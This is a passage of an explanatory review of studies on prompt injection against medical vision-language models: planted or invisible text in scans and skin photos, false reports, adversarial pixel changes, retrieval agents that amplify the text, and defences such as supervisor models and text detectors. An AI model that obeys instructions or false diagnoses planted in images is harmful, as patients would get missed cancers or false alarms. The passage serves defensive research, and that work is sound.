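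The experiment was also limited to labels and logos, although nearly half of the marked slides in the survey had tissue that was outlined or otherwise marked. Even without a false statement, a circle around a tumour could bias a model towards classifying the tissue inside as cancerous.

Finally, the experiment used as many false labels as true ones, whereas the notes on real slides are usually right. To estimate how many patients this problem could affect, researchers would need to know how often a note is wrong for its slide, for example because someone copied a stage from another case. Neither the German survey nor the public one measured that.

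## Hidden instructions and false reports in scans

In the summer of 2024, Clusmann and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could make a model report a healthy organ when the image showed cancer. The experiment shows how an attacker could alter a diagnosis by changing only the model's input.

### An instruction to report a healthy organ

The team used images from 18 patients whose cancers were easy to see and had been confirmed by tissue examination. There were three patients for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver; photographs of melanomas; endoscopy of cancers in the digestive tract; and stained tissue slides. The CT and MRI images came from hospital servers and the rest from public websites. Models may have seen some of the public images in training, which could make the cancers easier to recognise but can't explain why a model missed them when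 the instruction was present.

Each model had to describe the scan by filling in a short template. The team put the instruction in the typed request, in the scan itself, or in another image sent just before it. In some versions, they made the text in the images harder to see. They sent every combination three times.

To qualify for the experiment, a model had to recognise the organ at least half the time. Claude 3 Opus did so 59% of the time, Reka Core 74%, GPT-4o 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%. The template may have lowered these scores a little, since models sometimes wrote that the liver was absent and then described it and its lesion under the next heading. Google's Gemini 1.5 was excluded because its safety restrictions blocked radiology images. Blocking the images also prevents this attack, but it makes the model useless for reading scans.

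A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. If a model refused to give false information, or admitted that it was leaving out pathologies as instructed, the physician counted the answer as harmless.

| Model and version | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it | Reported attack success rate | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
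| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core (May 2024) | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The attack success rate here is the difference between the miss rates with and without the instruction, although the reported figure for Claude 3 Opus is two points lower than this difference. The last column is a further calculation, the increase in missed lesions divided by the share of lesions the model found without the instruction. GPT-4o and Reka Core both lost about 86% of the detections they would otherwise have made. GPT-4o's reported attack success rate was clearly higher because Reka Core missed 41% of lesions even without the instruction, so its rate could not have gone above 59%.

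The increase was statistically significant for every model. The paper reports 594 attacks, but the miss rates with the instruction come from 509 answers, only 81 of them from Claude 3 Opus. All the answers concern the same 18 patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a rise from 22% to 89% is far too large to be explained by the choice of patients.

These rates combine all three routes, so they don't measure the effect of image-embedded text alone. Instructions in the typed request and in the image were both harmful in almost all observations, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more resistant. Instructions in the preceding image were less harmful overall. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a model may have written out the hidden instruction in its reply to the first image, where its safety training was more likely to catch it.

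### Fainter text and different image types

An attacker would probably prefer text that a doctor doesn't notice. Faint or tiny text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as plain text did. Faint text misled the two Claude models much less than plain text did. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions when the text was faint and 69% when it was plain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% when the text was faint and 58% when it was plain.

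Claude 3 Opus missed fewer lesions with the faint instruction than with no instruction (35%). The instruction is very unlikely to have helped the model find lesions, so the difference is presumably noise. The faint text had no measurable effect, most likely because the model couldn't read it. If so, the instruction failed because of the model's poor vision rather than any resistance to manipulation, and a successor with better vision could be more vulnerable to the same image.

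The attack worked on every image type. Averaged over the four models, its success rate was 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49% for MRI, 58% for CT and 61% for tissue slides. Only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant, and even that should be read cautiously because there were only three patients per image type. A model missed more lesions without the instruction than with it in only one of the 24 combinations of model and image type. A later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tests the attack on surgical video clips with and without visible bleeding.

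### An ethical reminder and a second model

In September 2024 the team tested two defenses for the four models, separately and together. One added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to keep to the highest ethical standards. The other used a second instance of the same model as a supervisor. The supervisor received the first instance's answer, was told to search the image for malicious content, and could either repeat the answer or write a better one.

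None of the defences worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The supervisor's failure is not very surprising, because this second instance received the same image and had the same weaknesses as the first, so the planted text could mislead it too.

The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which missed the lesion in 15 of 54 attacks (27.8%) with the ethical reminder, down from 35 of 54 (64.8%) without it. These figures include any lesions the model would have missed without an attack. It missed 17% of lesions on clean images, so the reminder seems to have prevented most, but not all, of the additional misses caused by the instruction.

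Clusmann and colleagues credit Anthropic's research on alignment, or training a model to act in line with people's intentions and values. That may be right, but Claude 3 Opus came from the same company only four months earlier and didn't improve. The researchers say that no one can trace the cause of such differences unless developers publish their training methods.

### A false report on brain scans

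*OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* tested whether planted text would also make models find disease in healthy people, which the oncology experiment couldn't show. Ten VLMs, none validated for clinical diagnosis, had to decide whether each of 600 brain MRI examinations showed a tumour. The five conditions covered clean images, images with visible text from a radiology report, images with text that people can't see, and prompts designed to defend the model. The team analysed 27,000 answers, fewer than the 30,000 that ten models, 600 examinations and five conditions would produce, so some combinations must be missing.

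The models were mediocre on unaltered images. Median sensitivity was 79% and median specificity was 59%, so a typical model mistakenly reported tumours in 41% of healthy scans.

| Condition | Median false-positive rate | Median attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 41% | – |
| Visible report text | 100% | 97% |
| Text that people can't see | 84% | 57% |
| Text that people can't see, with a defensive prompt | 67% | 44% |

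With the visible report, all ten models diagnosed a tumour in every healthy scan, so their specificity was zero. Judging from these errors, the planted text on those scans almost certainly reported a tumour, because a report of a normal brain would have pushed the models towards the correct answer.

The false-positive rate covers only scans without a tumour. On scans that did show one, the models would have found more tumours than before if the planted text correctly reported a tumour, and would probably have missed most of them if it denied one. The attack success rate doesn't show which text those scans carried. It was 97%, while the models called 100% of healthy scans tumours, so it must also count something else, perhaps the answers on tumour scans.

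Planted text can ruin a model's specificity while its sensitivity looks excellent. Suppose a model with the median scores reads 100 scans with a tumour and 100 healthy ones. Someone then adds the same false report to all 200 scans, and the model copies it every time.

| | No added text | Every report says "tumour" | Every report says "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans called tumour | 79 | 100 | 0 |
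| Tumour scans called healthy | 21 | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy scans called healthy | 59 | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy scans called tumour | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 50% | 50% |

When every report says "tumour", the model stops using the scans, yet its sensitivity rises from 79% to 100%. A hospital that checked only for missed tumours would conclude that the model had improved. Accuracy falls by 19 points to 50%, but this could be mistaken for the score of a poor model that still uses the images. Most patients who have a scan don't have a brain tumour, so false alarms would be more common in practice than in this example. If 5 of 100 patients had a tumour, 95 of the model's 100 alarms would be false.

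The last column shows the oncology experiment, where the planted text hid disease. In that experiment, a test set of only healthy patients would have produced a perfect score.

The 97% for the visible report and the 33% to 67% for the planted instruction come from experiments that differ in too many ways to show whether a false report is more dangerous than a command. The brain scans came with a yes-or-no question that the report answered directly. The models already tended to report a tumour, so the report had to change their answers less than an instruction to deny an obvious cancer did. The experiments also used different models and calculated success differently. A false report may still be more dangerous, since a model is more likely to treat a command to ignore cancer as suspect.

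A missed cancer can go untreated for months, whereas a false alarm usually leads a radiologist to look at the scan again. If a model suddenly reported a tumour in every patient, staff would notice within a day, but they would be much less likely to notice a false report on a single scan.

### Text that people can't see

A model computes from the pixel values in the file, so differences too small for a person to notice can still affect its answer. The brain MRI study used this to add text that human reviewers couldn't perceive. The hidden text had a median attack success rate of 57%, compared with 97% for the visible report. Median accuracy with the hidden text was 43%, compared with 69% on clean images.

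As in the oncology experiment, hiding the text made it less effective at misleading the models, but the size of this effect varied by model. Even with the defensive prompt, three of the ten models labelled every healthy scan as a tumour when the text was hidden.

The study's defence, which it calls "immune prompting" and describes as having several stages, appears to give only partial protection. On images with hidden text, it raised median accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered the median false-positive rate from 84% to 67%. The false-positive rate on clean images was 41%, so the hidden text had added about 43 points and the defence removed 17 of them, or roughly two fifths. This calculation is approximate because the figures are medians across ten models.

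Both studies recommend that people check the models' answers. Inspecting the image for suspicious writing won't reveal hidden text, but a radiologist who reads the scan without relying on the model will still see a healthy brain, because the text doesn't change the anatomy. This takes about as much time as reading the scan without AI, and saving that time is often the reason for using a model.

The brain MRI study also recommends two safeguards outside the prompt: software that treats any text in an image as untrusted input, and records of where each image came from.

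### Whether a medical model resists better

All the models in the oncology experiment were general-purpose. In the conference abstract *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, and three general models from 2025 on the same mix of images (18 confirmed cancers, three for each of the six types).

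They also tried a wordless attack called an adversarial perturbation, in which software calculates small changes to many pixels that together push the model towards a wrong answer. Attackers can calculate these changes directly if they have the model's parameters. Otherwise, they can calculate them on other models and hope that they also work on the target model.

| Model | Success of planted instructions | Success of pixel changes calculated on other models |
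|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Planted instructions succeeded least often against MedGemma, and Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training increases resistance. The evidence for this is thin, because with 18 patients, the ten-point gap between MedGemma and Claude 4 Sonnet amounts to about two patients. MedGemma also differs from the other models in size, developer and general ability, any of which could affect its resistance. A fairer comparison would be with Gemma 3, its general-purpose counterpart, because the two differ mainly in their medical training.

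A low score can also reflect a weakness in the model. A model that reads small text badly, or is worse at following instructions in general, will obey fewer planted ones. And if the success rate is a difference between two miss rates, as in the oncology experiment, a model that already misses many cancers on clean images has less room for its miss rate to rise. Reka Core is an example of how much this can distort a ranking.

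The models ranked differently in their vulnerability to pixel changes. Claude 4.1 Opus, the most vulnerable to planted instructions, resisted most of the transferred pixel changes, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly all of them. Changes calculated on MedGemma itself succeeded against it more than 80% of the time. This matters more for MedGemma than it would for GPT-5, because anyone can download MedGemma's parameters and use them to calculate such changes.

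In 2024, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4o and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, the rates were 57% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two teams may not have used the same images or calculations, so small changes mean little, but the problem remained. All of these models now have successors, whose rates could be higher or lower.

### Who could alter an image on its way to a model

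None of the text attacks required access to a model's parameters. The attacker only had to change something the model would receive, and a scan is handled many times before it reaches a model. Clusmann and colleagues describe several points where an attacker could make such a change. The last column of the table adds which copies of the scan would change.

| Stage | Who could alter the image | Copies affected |
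|---|---|---|
| Imaging outside the hospital | Staff at the imaging provider, or an intruder in its systems | Potentially every copy, including the one that the hospital's doctors see |
| Transfer to the hospital | Someone who handles the disc or gains access to the server | The hospital's copy, but not the provider's original |
| Storage in the hospital | An insider, or an intruder in the hospital's systems | The stored copy and anything made from it later |
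| Sending the image to the model | Malicious software in the user's web browser, or someone with access at the model's provider | Only the copy that the model receives |

Imaging providers often hand over scans on unprotected discs, and the servers that replace discs vary in security. Most hospitals would use a model that runs on an outside company's computers, so the image would have to leave the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension would be enough to change what a doctor sends to the model. They list cybercriminals, blackmailers, insiders and political actors as possible attackers, and add that hospital staff are often overworked and hospital cybersecurity underfunded.

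How well an attacker has to hide the text depends on when they alter the scan. If they alter it before the hospital stores it, the radiologist will see the same image as the model and would notice obvious text. If they alter it as it is sent to the model, the doctor's screen still shows a clean scan, so the text could be as large as the attacker likes. The results for visible text are therefore the relevant ones for attacks at that later stage.

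Late changes are easier to detect afterwards if the hospital keeps an exact copy of what the model received. It can then compare that copy with the stored scan to find any added text. If the stored scan already contains the text, the comparison won't reveal it, and the hospital would need the original from the scanner or proof from the imaging provider that the file hasn't changed since.

If a hospital ran a downloadable model such as MedGemma on its own computers, its images wouldn't have to pass through an outside company. This wouldn't protect against text that someone had added earlier, and the attacker could first test the altered image on an identical copy of the model.

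Both research teams added the text to images themselves, so their results show what happens once an attacker has access, not how likely an attacker is to get it. An attacker also might not need to alter many scans. In a typical ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand payment to unlock them. Healthcare in Europe, a trade publication, describes a variation in which they would instead corrupt a small percentage of the files, leaving the hospital unable to tell which ones were still accurate.

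## False diagnoses written on skin images

Surgical ink misled older skin classifiers, even though they couldn't read text. In a 2026 experiment with current VLMs, which can read it, the models' diagnoses of skin lesions almost always matched a single false word written on the image.

### One false word

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, used 52 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, half showing harmless moles and half invasive melanomas. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis under the microscope. In April 2026 the team submitted the images to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the companies' ordinary websites. The team asked the models to classify each lesion as benign or malignant and fill in eight other fields, including the patient's age, the lesion's size and the model's confidence from 0 to 100.

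Each image came in four versions: unaltered, with one word written on it, with the word in the file's metadata, and with the word in both places. The word always stated the opposite of the true diagnosis. Three attempts per version gave 1,872 diagnoses.

| Model | Melanomas it caught, unaltered | Moles it called benign, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, false word on image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
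| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 62.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 59.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 58.3% | 1.9% |

The counts use the majority of the three attempts, and the accuracy figures use every attempt. With the word added, each model misdiagnosed every image it had diagnosed correctly without it (33 for Claude, 30 for each of the others), a flip rate of 100%.

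The effect was strong enough to overcome Gemini's heavy bias towards answering "benign". Gemini called 48 of the 52 lesions benign on unaltered images, but it called all 26 moles malignant when the false word was added. The study had no neutral word for comparison, but distraction alone couldn't explain why the models' answers moved towards malignant on moles and towards benign on melanomas.

The models' accuracy was already low without the false diagnoses, though. Even Claude's score of 33 out of 52 is only weak evidence that it could tell these lesions apart, because random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Many of the moles were atypical, which made the task harder than usual. As with the pathology slides, the experiment therefore doesn't show that text can make a model miss an obvious cancer.

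Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case, since an attacker would have to know the right diagnosis to write the wrong one every time. If the written diagnoses were right half the time, a model that always copied them would score 50%, only about ten points below its score on unaltered images.

The usual signs of an unreliable answer were missing. The models contradicted themselves at least once in three attempts on 15% to 25% of unaltered images, but never when the false word was on the image. Average stated confidence rose slightly, from 69 to 71 for Claude, 87 to 89 for Gemini and 72 to 78 for GPT-5.4. Accuracy on the other medical fields barely changed, so the false diagnosis came with the same sort of description as before. The prompt required an answer in every field, even family history, which a picture of a mole can't show, and it gave the models no place to report anything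 odd.

The metadata result is harder to believe. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.6% when the word was only in the file's metadata, but Anthropic's *Vision* documentation states that Claude doesn't receive image metadata. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* states that the model doesn't process metadata or original file names. The websites may have given the models tools that opened the files separately, or something may have gone wrong when the team prepared the images. Güler and colleagues didn't investigate how the word reached the models, so this part of the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

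### Diagnoses of hidden lesions

A word written on a skin image can affect a model's diagnosis more than the lesion does, partly because some models make little use of the lesion. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model gave one for 88% of the images, typically basal cell carcinoma.

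Wang and colleagues also used MedGemma's image encoder on its own, matching each picture to the closest disease name. On four collections of skin images, this was on average ten percentage points more accurate than asking the complete model. The encoder was therefore not the main problem, since it had extracted useful information about the lesions that the complete model failed to use.

When asked to describe the lesion before deciding, MedGemma declined to diagnose 72% of the covered images, up from 12%. The team didn't add false text to any image, so it is unclear whether this prompt would also help against a written diagnosis. A model could describe a mole accurately and still copy a false diagnosis written on the image.

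### A second opinion from a search tool

Another approach is to have several components examine the image and compare their answers. An agent, a system in which a language model calls other software and uses the results, can do this. In *DermAgent* (2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues describe a dermatology agent in which GPT-4o directs seven tools, including a classifier and a search through 413,210 diagnosed cases. A separate program flags cases where the classifier and the search disagree.

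The flag can catch ordinary mistakes. In one example, the classifier suggested eczema, but the search found four similar cases of granuloma annulare, a usually harmless ring-shaped rash. The disagreement prompted the agent to look again, and it reached the right diagnosis. But the classifier and the search use the same image encoder, so anything that misleads the encoder could mislead both. Liu and colleagues didn't test the agent on images with false text.

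Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, published such a test in October, using a simpler agent that decides whether a skin lesion is cancer. It has three main components:

1. A segmentation model, Segment Anything (SAM), outlines the lesion so that software can crop the photo around it.
2. A retrieval tool compares the image with 1,609 reference photos and finds the five most similar. If at least three of them show cancer, the tool's answer is cancer.
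3. A reasoning model, which is a VLM, looks at the photo, calls the tools, considers the retrieved cases and gives the final answer.

The retrieval tool uses BiomedCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles (*BiomedCLIP*, 2023). Such training can make an encoder respond to words inside a picture. In *Dyslexify* (2025), written words lowered the accuracy of a similar encoder for skin lesions by up to 22%.

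Paul and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B in turn as the reasoning model and averaged the results. Both are small open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the newer one, Qwen2.5-VL, dates from early 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to agents built on the large commercial models of late 2026.

### Why cropping first keeps the text legible

The team ran the agent in two ways, giving the retrieval tool either the whole photo or only the cropped lesion. The reasoning model, the false text and the reference photos stayed the same.

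BiomedCLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink a phone photo considerably, along with any text in it, before the encoder can use it. In one example, shrinking the whole photo left the false text 2.6 pixels high, too small for the encoder to read. A crop covers a smaller area and needs less shrinking, so the same text was still 9.1 pixels high. In the team's measurements, the encoder began to respond to the meaning of text at a height of around 6 to 10 pixels.

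The false text also affected which reference photos the tool retrieved. When the text wrongly said there was no cancer, the share of non-cancer cases among the five results rose by 37 percentage points with cropping and 10 without it. When the text wrongly said there was cancer, the share of cancer cases rose by 31 points with cropping and 8 without it.

Cropping can also protect the retrieval tool by removing the text from the image, as it did with surgical ink in the older classifier experiment. When the false text was outside the crop, the tool and the reasoning model were both wrong in at most 9% of cases. The rate was just as low without cropping, because shrinking the whole photo made the text illegible to the encoder.

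Developers wouldn't notice any of this by testing on unaltered photos, where the agent performed about equally well either way.

### Results on 344 photos

The main test used 344 photos of 206 patients from *PAD-UFES-20*, which Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020) collected with smartphones in Brazil. The photos show three kinds of skin cancer and three other conditions, but the agent only had to choose between cancer and non-cancer. Each photo carried text that contradicted its diagnosis. The team adapted this text from the oncology experiment by Clusmann and colleagues, but changed it to state a false finding.

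Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives about 50%. The team asked each question five times and counted an error as confident when at least four answers agreed on the wrong diagnosis. For comparison, the table includes results for a reasoning model that answered directly, without tools, and for photos that the team had blurred or heavily compressed.

| Photos | Measure | Model without tools | Agent, whole photo | Agent, crop first |
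|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Balanced accuracy | 74.1% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Unaltered | Confident wrong answers | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| False text | Balanced accuracy | 38.4% | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| False text | Confident wrong answers | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| Blurred or compressed | Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Blurred or compressed | Confident wrong answers | 18% | 19% | 19% |

The tools made the system slightly better on unaltered photos and considerably worse on photos with false text. The false text increased confident wrong answers by 23 percentage points in the model without tools and by 39 points in the agent that cropped first, 1.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.13). When the agent used the whole photo, the increase was 1.4 times as large as without tools.

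The retrieved cases seem to account for most of this difference. When the team removed them, confident wrong answers fell from 44% to 31% with cropping and from 38% to 30% without it, close to the 29% for the model without tools. The reasoning model apparently treated the retrieved cases as independent support for the false text, even though the text had influenced which cases were retrieved.

Stated confidence was again a poor indicator of accuracy. With false text and cropping, the reasoning models reported an average confidence of 86% but got about three quarters of their answers wrong.

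Without tools, the small models still had a balanced accuracy of 38% with false text, compared with 0% to 2% for the three commercial chatbots in the dermoscopy study. This doesn't show that small models are safer, because the studies used different images and text, and here again a model can seem to resist false text because it reads poorly.

### How many errors disagreement can reveal

Suppose a clinic accepts the agent's answer when the retrieval tool and the reasoning model agree, and sends the case to a doctor when they disagree. Paul and colleagues calculated how many errors this could catch. Every case falls into one of these groups:

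| Share of cases | Retrieval tool | Reasoning model | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Right | Right | No |
| p₂ | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| p₃ | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| p₄ₐ | Wrong | Wrong, same answer | No |
| p₄b | Wrong | Wrong, different answer | Yes |

The last group is always empty when there are only two possible diagnoses, because two components that are both wrong must give the same diagnosis. If a lesion is cancer, for example, the only wrong answer is non-cancer.

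At least one component is wrong in p₂ + p₃ + p₄ₐ of all cases, which the team calls faulty cases. The two disagree in p₂ + p₃. The share of faulty cases that disagreement reveals is therefore:

R = (p₂ + p₃) / (p₂ + p₃ + p₄ₐ)

This equals 1 minus the share of faulty cases in which both are wrong. The test gave the following results, where the figures marked "about" follow from the published ones:

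| | Crop first | Whole photo |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (p₄ₐ) | 55% | 35% |
| Only one wrong (p₂ + p₃) | about 22% | about 46% |
| Both right (p₁) | about 23% | about 19% |
| Both wrong, as a share of faulty cases | 71% | 43% |
| R | 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 | 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 |

Comparing the two answers would therefore reveal 29 of every 100 faulty cases with cropping and 57 without it. In the test of 344 photos, this comparison would have missed about 189 joint errors with cropping and about 120 without it.

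The comparison would work much better if the components made errors independently. If each were wrong in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and exactly one would be wrong in 18%. R would then be 18/19, or about 95%. False text removes this independence because both components read it. Even when the reasoning model had no access to the retrieved cases, it and the retrieval tool were both wrong in 38% of cases with cropping.

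R is slightly too high as a measure of the benefit to patients, because it also counts cases in which only the retrieval tool was wrong and the agent's final answer was right. With the whole photo, only the reasoning model was wrong in 38% of all cases, and both it and the retrieval tool were wrong in 35%. Checking whether the two disagree would therefore catch 38 of every 73 wrong final answers, or 52%.

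The formula's limit applies only to comparing two yes-or-no answers. If each component had to name one of the six conditions, both could be wrong and still disagree, which would reveal some of the joint errors. Paul and colleagues didn't test this approach. It might not help much if the text on the image named a specific disease, since both components could copy that name.

### A broader check and a text detector

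The team also tried a broader check that raised an alarm if the two answers differed or if simple measurements of sharpness, contrast and text-like patterns were unusual. After an alarm, the reasoning model answered again without the retrieved cases, and the system gave no diagnosis if the new answers were inconsistent.

With the whole photo, this reduced confident wrong answers from 38% to 16%, but the system answered only 82% of cases. With cropping, it reduced them only from 44% to 40%, and the system answered 88% of cases. The extra measurements detected only 11% of the cases in which both components were wrong.

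CRAFT, a neural network built to locate writing in pictures, did much better. It examined the photos at full resolution. With its threshold set to flag 5% of unaltered photos, it flagged 83% of the photos with false text and, with cropping, 87% of the cases in which both components were wrong. It succeeded because it only had to find the writing and didn't use it to make a diagnosis.

A 5% false-alarm rate could still be a burden if false text is rare. If 10 of 10,000 photos had it, the detector would find about eight of them and flag about 500 others. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in clinics that often photograph lesions next to rulers and paper labels, because the detector can't distinguish a false diagnosis from an ordinary label.

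### Neutral text, blur and compression

To check whether the meaning of the text mattered, the team measured how adding the text changed BiomedCLIP's encoding of each photo. BiomedCLIP encodes pictures and phrases in the same numerical space, so a photo's encoding can move towards a phrase's encoding. The team measured how closely the direction of this movement matched the false statement, then subtracted the average match with unrelated phrases of similar length. A score of zero means that the photo's encoding moved no more towards the false statement than it did, on average, towards the unrelated phrases.

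The score was 0.37 for false diagnoses and 0.04 for neutral text of the same size, position, contrast and length. It was 0.02 for blur and compression. Neither low score was distinguishable from zero. Blur and compression changed the encodings almost as much overall as the false diagnoses did (0.30 against 0.36), but not towards any diagnosis. The text is therefore unlikely to have misled the retrieval tool simply by covering part of the lesion. The published result for neutral text covers only the encoder, so it doesn't show how often neutral text would change the agent's final answer.

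The team also ruled out some other explanations. SAM's outlines were nearly the same with and without the text, so the text hadn't made the software crop the wrong area. Biopsies had confirmed all the cancers but only some of the other conditions, so some reference diagnoses could have been wrong. But on the 201 photos with biopsy results, false text increased confident wrong answers 1.66 times as much in the agent that cropped first as in the model without tools. For all photos, the ratio was 1.70.

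BiomedCLIP had the highest score of the three encoders the team measured, and the general-purpose CLIP had the lowest, at 0.27. The complete agent used only BiomedCLIP, so an agent with a different encoder might retrieve fewer misleading cases.

### A repeat with photos from Argentina

Paul and colleagues repeated the test on 309 photos of 225 patients from the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires. The agent still searched the Brazilian reference photos, and its balanced accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 70.3% with cropping. Of the Buenos Aires photos, 71% showed cancer, compared with 47% in the Brazilian collection.

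| | Brazil | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, crop first | 55% | 49% |
| Both wrong, whole photo | 35% | 31% |
| Difference | 20 points | 18 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 12 to 28 | 9 to 27 |

Cropping first led to more joint errors in both countries. The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the effect is the same size in each.

The patients in both collections mostly had light skin. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* (Ricci Lara, Rodríguez Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) reports skin tone for 566 patients on a six-step scale, and only five had skin darker than the third step. Both collections also excluded photos in which ink or other markings hid the lesion, so the test left out some of the most heavily marked photos that dermatologists take.

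## Arrows and labels in the exam images used to rate models

Markings can also help a model get the right answer, as the true labels on pathology slides did. This is a problem in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to rate models. Many medical benchmarks take their images from teaching cases, in which a doctor has often drawn an arrow to show students the abnormality. A model that answers such a question correctly may get credit for finding an abnormality that the doctor had already marked.

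*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six benchmarks for hints of this kind. Together the benchmarks contain 7,706 multiple-choice questions and 13,940 images, from sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) image quiz.

### Text that gives away the answer

The team found text in 5,645 images (40%) and arrows, circles or other added markup in 4,970 (36%). Some images may be in both counts.

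Very little of the text in the images reveals an answer. In a separate check, 4,122 questions had text in an image. The text overlapped at least partly with the correct answer in 172 of them, and GPT-5.4 rated 65 as being at high risk of giving it away. Those 65 make up less than 1% of all questions, so getting every one right by reading the text would raise a model's score by less than one percentage point.

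In one of these questions, the model had to identify the type of calcification in a 77-year-old man with heart disease. The images included a table that named the correct option, "Dystrophic calcification", and none of the other options in full. One model chose the right answer and cited the table. Without the images, it chose a different answer. Removing the images also removed the scans, so this doesn't prove that the table caused the change, but the model's explanation makes it likely.

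The question comes from MedThinkVQA, which Yao, Wang and colleagues built from the European Society of Radiology's teaching cases (*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, 2026). They removed 137 cases because the patient's written history gave away the diagnosis, but that check didn't cover words inside the images. Several of them later worked on the audit.

Editing the image could repair only 15 of the 65 questions, often because the others needed their labels. Wang and colleagues didn't complete a before-and-after test on those 15. The figure of 65 therefore counts questions in which text could reveal the answer, not how often models used that text.

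### Removing the marks from 200 images

There was good reason to expect arrows to help models. In *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2024) drew arrows, boxes and circles at the known locations of abnormalities on chest X-rays. They tested BiomedCLIP and a similar encoder because the scientific articles used to train these models often contain such marks. The marks raised the AUC for identifying the abnormality by up to 0.185, from 0.604 to 0.789. They helped much less in telling malignant lung nodules from benign ones, which takes more than knowing where to look. BiomedCLIP's best AUC on that task rose only from 0.550 to 0.568.

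Wang and colleagues ran a paired test to measure how the marks affect benchmark scores. They used GPT-5.4 to pick out 856 questions in which an added mark pointed directly to a finding relevant to the answer but wasn't essential to the question. They sampled 370 of these and used software to erase the marks and fill in the gaps. After an automated check for leftover traces and damage, they kept 200 pairs of images.

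The team tested 16 models or model settings, running each ten times on both versions of every question. They published individual results for eight of them:

| Model | Change in accuracy without the mark (percentage points) | Answers citing the mark that were right with it and wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.40 | 6.5% |
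| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | −1.50 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 | 13.4% |

Three of these models lost more than three points, equivalent to six to eight of the 200 questions. The average loss across all 16 was about 1.1 points, judging from the published averages for each model family.

The effect on a complete benchmark would be smaller, because the 200 questions all had strong hints, while only 856 of the full 7,706 do. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy fell by 3.75 percentage points on those 856, it would get about 32 more questions wrong, which would lower its overall score by about 0.4 points. That could still change the order of two models with similar scores.

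It is hard to explain why GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 points while both the larger GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano lost almost nothing. Some of the difference may be chance, and the published results for the image test have no confidence intervals. In a related experiment, the team took 306 questions where the correct option was the longest, lengthened one or two wrong options, and ran each version 20 times. GPT-5.4-mini lost 2.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 4.98. The image test had fewer questions and fewer runs, so its figures are probably at least as uncertain.

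The editing could also have lowered accuracy, since the software had to guess what was under each arrow. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edited images, judged 45 valid and had a minor concern about the other, so serious damage was probably rare. But models did most of the screening, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also selected the hints and judged whether explanations used them. The experts' review of a sample can't show how many hints the screening missed.

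### Present, mentioned or needed

A mark in an image doesn't always affect a model's answer, even when the model's explanation mentions it. Wang and colleagues therefore check both whether the explanation refers to the mark and whether the answer becomes wrong when the mark is removed.

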